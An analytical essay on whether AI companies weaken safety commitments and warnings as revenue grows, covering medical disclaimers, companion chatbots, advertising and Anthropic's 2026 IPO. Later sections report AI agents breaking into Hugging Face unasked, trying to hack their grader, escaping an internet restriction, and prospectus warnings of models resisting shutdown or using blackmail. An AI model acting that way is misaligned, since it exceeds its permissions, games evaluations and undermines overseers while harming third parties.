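Some changes do look like companies learning from experience. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because rushed tests were worse, though the longer interval was also more convenient. Learning could lead companies mostly to weaken their policies if the early versions were too ambitious or too precise. It doesn't explain as well why companies described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings, although Zhu points out that the people who write accounts of policy changes may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

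New laws can also lead companies to weaken their promises. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Microsoft said it had made discussions of its framework less frequent "to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code for AI developers requires a review only every twelve months, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. But the California law cannot explain the general pattern, because 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them before it took effect, compared with 72% afterwards.

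All four possible causes grew stronger between 2023 and 2026, and Zhu could trace framework revisions at only seven companies. We have only the companies' own explanations of their motives. The companies with the most AI revenue also tend to face the strongest competition and have the most experience with dangerous capabilities, so comparing companies cannot isolate the effect of revenue.

Anthropic has promised that if every competitor with a highly capable model adopts strong safeguards, it will match them or delay its own models. Competition would then no longer be a reason to proceed without such safeguards, but the revenue from proceeding would remain, so Anthropic's response could help distinguish the influence of revenue from that of competition.

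## What AI products tell their users about risk

Very few people read a frontier safety framework. Most see an AI company's safety messaging in the product itself, as a sentence in a chatbot's answer, a line of small print below it or a pop-up with a helpline number. The developer shapes the answer by training the model. The platform operator, the company that runs the service people use, decides on the small print and pop-ups. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, but a firm that builds a health app on OpenAI's model is only an operator.

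### The missing medical disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often AI models tell users they are not doctors. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, to ask what each one meant. In early 2025 they gave each question and image three times to a series of models released since 2022.

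| Release year | Language models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure depends heavily on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57% of its answers. The other eight models averaged about 1% when each is counted equally, so most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers a year earlier than the table suggests.

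For image-reading models, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Three of the four 2025 models were at or near zero, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four is about 10%, so the decline is real for the other three models but overstated for the group.

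### What the phrase search left out

The researchers searched for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They chose not to count advice to see a doctor, because it does not describe the model's limits. Counting such advice gives very different results. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the answers told the patient to consult a professional. The advice was more urgent for more urgent cases. One of the four models was xAI's Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study.

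How often models give disclaimers also varies with the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave one in all 25 of their text answers but in none of their five answers about images.

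Advising users to "see a doctor" is often more useful than warning them that the AI's answer may be wrong, since it tells them what to do. But without that warning, someone who reads a confidently worded but mistaken explanation of chest pain, followed by advice to see a doctor if it gets worse, may decide to wait.

Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through a programming interface, so they could not see warnings that the operator places around an answer. OpenAI (2025) notes that ChatGPT displays a general reminder to check important facts, separate from the model's answers. The reminder is the same whether a user asks about a headache or a stroke, so users can't rely on it to judge which answers to distrust.

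### Models released by late 2026

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication on current models. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to 19 mental health cases, written from the viewpoints of a clinician, a relative and the patient. Another AI model, checked against human coders, recorded the warnings. Overall, 11% of answers included a disclaimer and 85% recommended a professional. The table gives the figures for questions written as if by the patient, for an older and a newer model from each of six developers.

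| Older and newer model | "Not a doctor" | "See a professional" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% → 0% | 94% → 100% |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% → 1% | 98% → 93% |
| Alibaba: Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.8 Max | 91% → 4% | 99% → 100% |
| Moonshot: Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | 27% → 1% | 99% → 95% |
| xAI: Grok 4.3, Grok 4.6 | 56% → 40% | 98% → 100% |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% → 3% | 95% → 94% |

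Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across all the generations they tested, and these pairs skip the models in between. But disclaimers fell in five of the six pairs, while referrals hardly changed. The exception was Grok, since Grok 3 gave patients no disclaimers and Grok 4.3 included them in over half its answers to patients. Flathers and colleagues used different questions and a different definition from Sharma and colleagues, so the 11% does not mean that disclaimers have recovered from 0.97%.

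### Why the disclaimers went

Greater accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain why newer models give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurately a model read medical images, the less often it gave a disclaimer (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models are more accurate and give fewer disclaimers, so anything else that changed over the same years would produce a similar correlation. The share of GPT-4o's mammogram responses that included a disclaimer also fell from 11.7% to zero between its May and November 2024 versions, which seems too fast for a gain in accuracy to explain.

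The answers are also not reliable enough to make warnings unnecessary. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations from four countries. Depending on the country, 19% to 24% of GPT-5's health conversations counted as high-risk, as did 30% to 41% of those with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-5. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a worse result from another study, but that study covered only five chatbots and used questions meant to trip them up.

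Another explanation is that disclaimers annoy people and convey little. In its October 2025 rules for its models, OpenAI asks for a concise statement that the assistant is not a professional "and/or" a recommendation to seek qualified help. Its example answer to a question about dizziness contains only the recommendation. When a user mentions suicide, OpenAI lists a reply beginning "I am not a therapist" as a violation and prefers a sympathetic reply that gives a crisis line. A phrase search for disclaimers would score the rejected reply as safer.

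These rules allowed OpenAI's models to omit disclaimers, although OpenAI published them after most of the decline in disclaimers had occurred. The models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 against OpenAI's published rules and found that it followed them 79% of the time on average, but less often when giving advice in regulated fields such as medicine.

Some evidence suggests that disclaimers convey little. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relation to how often its answers could cause harm, so a patient could not have used them to spot the dangerous answers. This supports targeting warnings better as much as it supports having fewer of them.

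Critics prefer a commercial explanation. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people use AI at MIT, says in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that removing disclaimers increases use because people worry less about false advice. This is plausible, but no internal document has shown that a company removed disclaimers for this reason, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish what caused the change. Disclaimer rates do not follow revenue. Mistral, a French developer that earns far less than OpenAI, also had rates close to zero in the 2026 study. Competition for users fits this pattern better than revenue already earned, because it could affect both small and large companies.

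### Small print at Google

Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. The Guardian found in February 2026 that no such warning appeared when users first saw medical advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the company did not dispute this finding or deny that the disclaimer appeared below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Like "STOP" in the British gambling slogan, the warning was present but less prominent than the product.

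A month earlier, Google had withdrawn several health summaries after another Guardian investigation, according to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026). In that case, bad publicity was enough to change the product without a new law.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

Warnings about emotional harm moved in the opposite direction. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often as friends or romantic partners. Its chats once carried the notice "everything Characters say is made up!" This warned users about false information, but a teenager who knows that a character is invented can still become dependent on it.

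| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces a helpline pop-up, a revised notice that the AI is not a person and an alert after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats with children; Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | Meta says it will train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
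| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI introduces parental controls in September |
| September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots; more families sue Character.AI | In October Character.AI announces that it will bar under-18s from open-ended chats |

Litigation fits these dates best. Character.AI published its first list of changes as soon as the first lawsuit became public, so it had presumably prepared them while expecting trouble. The main regulation, a California law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, took effect only in January 2026. Regulators may still have contributed to the October 2025 ban, which came seven weeks after the FTC's orders.

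Lawsuits against one company did not make a competitor cautious. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that Meta began to allow explicit romantic role-play after families sued Character.AI. Meta tightened its rules only when reporters and a senator began scrutinizing Meta itself.

OpenAI's record is less clear-cut. In August 2024, when describing its safety testing of GPT-4o, it warned that users might form attachments to the model and need less human contact. In early August 2025, about three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, it added reminders to take breaks. On the day of the lawsuit, it conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a dependent user is most likely to have. In October it extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania.

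Companies building on OpenAI's models can't switch that rule off, but they can override the rule about medical disclaimers, which OpenAI ranked lower. The stricter rule covers the harm that families were suing over. While tightening this limit on intimate conversations, OpenAI said in the same document that it was exploring a "grown-up mode" that would permit erotica.

The changes also differ in whom they make responsible for safety. A break reminder leaves it to the user to stop, and parental controls depend on parents to set them up. Character.AI's ban made the company responsible and lost it customers, though the company said that fewer than 10% of its users had reported being under 18. In court, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Cigarette companies used warning labels in much the same way. Raine's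 family argued that the conversations had done harm despite the referrals, which is a reason not to judge a product by how many warnings it gives.

### Income from dependent users

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much revenue depends on these harms. OpenAI provided some of the necessary data in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

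| Assumption | Subscription income per year | Share of roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 million pay $20 a month | $288 million | 2.2% |
| 5% of them pay, the reported rate for all users | $14 million | 0.1% |

The true share could be higher, because more people will show such signs over a year than in a week, and because OpenAI described these conversations as hard to detect and measure. But it is probably far below the 38% of English alcohol revenue that came from drinking above the guideline, and OpenAI could afford to lose that revenue. Character.AI sells companionship, so its share is probably much larger. Neither company publishes its revenue by intensity of use, though a leak once revealed this breakdown for one bookmaker.

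Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports needed to study such harms. They found that only 4% of papers published by five leading AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025 addressed high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation. The figure for six universities was 6%, so university researchers had not made up for this. In its 2026 share filing, Anthropic called AI's effects on mental health "not yet fully understood".

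### Advertising in chatbots

Under a flat subscription, someone who uses a chatbot six hours a day pays the same as someone who uses it once a week, but costs more to serve. The operator wants both to renew but has little reason to prolong each session. Advertising gives it more reason to do so, because longer sessions create more chances to show ads.

Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. The New Republic reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the decision, arguing that the company risked copying social media's pursuit of engagement. In December 2025, Meta, whose business already relied on advertising, had started using people's conversations with its AI to choose what to show them.

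OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers, that it would show no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, and that none would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. These promises remove the most direct way to profit from a user in distress, but OpenAI still has an incentive to lengthen other conversations, including those of a lonely person who talks about cooking or football for most of the night. OpenAI also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it has not published the figures for advertising income by length of use that outsiders would need to check this.

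## AI companies' warnings at record revenue, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had record revenue, and both asked for limits on their own industry. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that companies soften their safety messages as revenue grows. Anthropic's case is especially informative because it went public that November, and securities law required it to tell investors about the dangers its chief executive was describing in essays.

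### Revenue and warnings rise together

Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Public warning or request |
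|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | Endorses a California law on safety policies |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warns of damage to civilisation |
| April to June 2026 | About $11.5 billion | Amodei complains that politics moves too slowly for AI |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Amodei asks the industry to slow down |

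The 2025 figure comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are estimates based on the half-year total and the 47% growth that Israel National News reports for the third quarter.

In a 38-page essay in January, Amodei warned of the "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September he made a more specific request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI models more capable. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

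Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depended on competitors and governments.

Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause only seven months earlier. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on that history, notes that each time Anthropic loosened its policy, its valuation was higher. This proves little, because its valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have come at a higher one.

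### OpenAI, Meta and the others

OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman had called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025, but mandatory rules need not include it, so OpenAI's call for them was not necessarily a reversal. Still, OpenAI was asking for more regulation when it had far more revenue to lose.

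Altman also agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal too. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

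Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less worried. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta warned less than Anthropic did, although delaying Muse was more cautious than its public statements. If dependence on AI revenue kept companies quiet, Meta should have been freer to warn than Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

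One explanation is that Meta was behind and wanted to catch up, while a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. But xAI was also behind, and Musk endorsed the proposal, though he gave up nothing by doing so because no rule yet bound anyone.

### The prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document for a share sale, on 1 June 2026. Journalists obtained a later draft in September, and the company filed the document publicly on 26 October. The risk factors section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begins on page 26.

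| Document | Pages on risk | All pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, leaked draft | 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | 38 | Over 250 | About 15% or less |

Anthropic added 13 pages of risks between the two versions of its IPO filing, but the rest of the document grew faster. The draft's page counts come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, and the other version's come from Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

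In the filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also wrote that models might "resist shutdown" or try blackmail to keep themselves running. When Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to find. Anthropic also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

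Many of these warnings end by describing how Anthropic itself could be harmed. For example, it wrote that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to public anger and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business" (Boston 25 News). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote for investors and said little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. His description is fair, but the purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors about risks to their money.

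### Why a long list of risks is weak evidence

Anthropic had to list its risks or face possible liability to investors. Its officers and directors sign the document that lists them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Warnings about AI have also become more common among companies that do not build it. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 American companies and found that the share of companies mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the Conference Board, a business research group.

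Most of these companies were not selling frontier models, so unusual candour about a dangerous product can't explain why their risk sections grew. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the disclosures were generic, with few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. A long section on AI risk is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

The content of Anthropic's warning is harder to dismiss as routine, because it mentioned human extinction, or something close to it, while the companies in that study mostly mentioned lawsuits and competition. But Anthropic's earlier warnings may have made this disclosure hard to avoid. If a chief executive has publicly described a danger to civilisation and the prospectus omits it, shareholders who sue can easily argue that the company should have disclosed it.

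Before the filing, The State of AI, a small news site, also argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction at little risk for five years, and had set its products apart by doing so. In a prospectus, the site said, the company would have to make the same statements under threat of liability. The legal explanation fits the S-1 well, but not the September essay, which no law required. Companies preparing a share sale usually say less in public, because securities law limits how they may promote it.

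### The filing beside the essay

| | September essay | S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| When | Possibly within 6 to 12 months | AI could outrun Anthropic's ability to test and safeguard it |
| What | A swarm of agents takes over the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Under what condition | More capable agents, as badly aligned as those in a recent incident | Too few safeguards, especially with misuse or high autonomy |
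| Consequence | The industry must slow down | Anthropic's business could suffer |

The essay's prediction about the internet uses no word as strong as "existential", but it is much more informative. Amodei gave a period and a scale of damage, so readers can check in late 2027 whether he was too pessimistic. The corresponding passages Boston 25 News quotes from the filing include neither a period nor a scale.

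After closely reading Anthropic's S-1, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

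The phrases "were misused" and "allowed to operate" with too much autonomy leave out who would be responsible for misusing the systems or allowing them that autonomy. Anthropic itself could be the one allowing it, since it plans to build more autonomous systems. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the September essay, Amodei had written that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

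Other passages in the filing count against Mowshowitz's reading. Anthropic warned investors about blackmail and resistance to shutdown, which a normal software company would not do. It also disclosed a sacrifice for safety, although Mowshowitz thought it was playing down its willingness to make them. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed training a new base model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

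The comparison also depends on which danger is meant. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Investors gain nothing by avoiding the shares for fear of extinction, since no other investment would survive it either. A company can therefore mention extinction in a prospectus with little effect on its share price. Telling investors that it might hold back its best product for a year would lower the price much more, so a company that wanted a high price would play down that possibility first. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint about safety costs better than his complaint about the danger itself.

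Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading.

### Do they believe it?

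People at Anthropic give much the same warnings when it is awkward for the company, which is the best evidence that they believe them. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who still leads its alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence, according to The State of AI.

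It is hard to see how Hubinger's public statements helped a company about to sell shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would turn such statements into a risk factor. Unlike the cigarette companies' scientists, who kept their alarm private, Hubinger expressed more alarm in public than his employer did in its filing. He also still held a senior position, which counts against the idea that all the worried employees had left.

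Amodei was concerned about AI risks long before Anthropic's record revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls working on them in 2016, years before he helped found the company.

However, a person could sincerely fear extinction and still be biased about who should be trusted to prevent it. Amodei believes that a careful company reduces the danger by building the technology itself, which is the most convenient belief for Anthropic. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

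### Who gains from the warnings

Critics pointed out that Amodei called for a slowdown three months after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 and two months before it sold the shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was then winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and thinks the industry should therefore not be left to regulate itself.

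Warnings can also help Anthropic win business customers. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Amodei is open about some of this. In the September essay he wrote that Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety. In November he said he had told new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic.

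The regulatory advantage could be larger. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

Prospective buyers in Anthropic's share sale cut their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion later that month. The Paypers links this cut to a company briefing on its finances, and a later one to a fall in technology shares. These figures don't show whether Amodei's essay raised or lowered the price, so they don't settle whether the warnings were good marketing.

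The proposal could be right even if it serves Anthropic's interests. Outside evaluators can find faults that embarrass the company that invited them, and the proposal would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, began evaluating Anthropic from the inside in October. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding supports Amodei's concern about AI that speeds up its own development, but it may also have impressed investors.

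### The summer's security incidents

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed that in July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They also tried to hack the system grading their performance.

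Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

The incidents explain the timing of the September essay better than revenue does. OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious within weeks of the incidents, while their revenue had been rising for years. But the incidents explain only some of the warnings, because Amodei had already warned of damage to civilisation in January. After the summer, he moved from asking society to prepare to asking the industry to slow down.

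The incidents also gave both companies a commercial reason for caution. Businesses will hesitate to give an AI agent access to their systems if such agents have just broken into other companies. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how model misbehaviour would affect "whether or not they can scale".

### What the companies gave up

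Both companies also paused work or held back products, which could count as costly signals.

| Company and date | What it did | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August | Little beyond its own account |
| Anthropic, August | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Little beyond its own account |
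| OpenAI, September | Paused tool-using work on its most capable models; shelved a release planned for October | Whether the model appeared |
| Anthropic, October | Let METR evaluate it from the inside | METR's reports |
| Anthropic, November | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; paused general release of new frontier models | Whether the models appeared; for the training delay, a related statement in the S-1 |

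OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI held back its new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations.

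Shelving a product is the most expensive of these acts and the easiest to verify, but it doesn't clearly show that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about money. Its agents had already attacked another company, and releasing a model that had performed badly on safety could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws.

Anthropic's training delay is clearer evidence in this respect. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it and that the company had used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems. The delay could also be expensive. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter and every later product arrived six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.8 billion lower in a quarter like the third. This is a high estimate,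 because existing products would keep selling and Anthropic might make up the lost time.

The delay is harder to verify than a shelved release. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to continue. Anthropic also released new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. The blog's author still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky. The S-1 therefore makes Amodei's later essay more credible, even though the company had described the delay to investors as a risk and he described it to the public as leadership.

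On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. He had proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement for the whole industry. Häggström had compared the September proposal to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would total 84 days, which Anthropic could use for safety research.

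This was still more than the company had offered in September, when it committed to outside evaluators but not to any slowdown of its own. Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, but only slightly. The gap between 14 days and 60 shows roughly how much it was willing to do without its competitors. A company might stop at 14 days because it is sincere but expects careless rivals to overtake it, or because it is seeking an advantage and wants the law to slow its rivals too.

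On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's structure gives this promise some support. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent trust generally elects most of the directors, so outside shareholders can't easily force the company to speed up. But the founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so they have a financial interest of their own that their voting power doesn't remove.

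Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic can delay a model by six weeks, but it would find a year without growth much harder to survive.

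### Lobbying

Lobbying is another test, because it shows what a company asks for when a specific rule is at stake. In February 2026, Anthropic supported regulation by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was about 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so the company could easily afford it, but a company that wanted no rules would have had little reason to make it.

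OpenAI's record is more mixed. Greg Brockman, its president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules is compatible with that opposition, because a single federal law could replace stricter state ones. Amodei also asked for federal law, but in November he opposed a broad ban on state rules, according to Mowshowitz.

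Anthropic has also lobbied against a restriction that would have lost it customers. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. This shows that Anthropic's support for regulation has limits when the government chooses the terms, but it doesn't make the company's warnings insincere, because a company can support safety rules and still think a particular one is mistaken.

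Anthropic's clearest loss of business came from the same dispute with the government. The Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two clashed over military use of Claude. Industry-wide rules would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, but here competitors were free to take the work Anthropic lost. However, the dispute was over how the model could be used, and Anthropic had not offered to stop building more capable ones.
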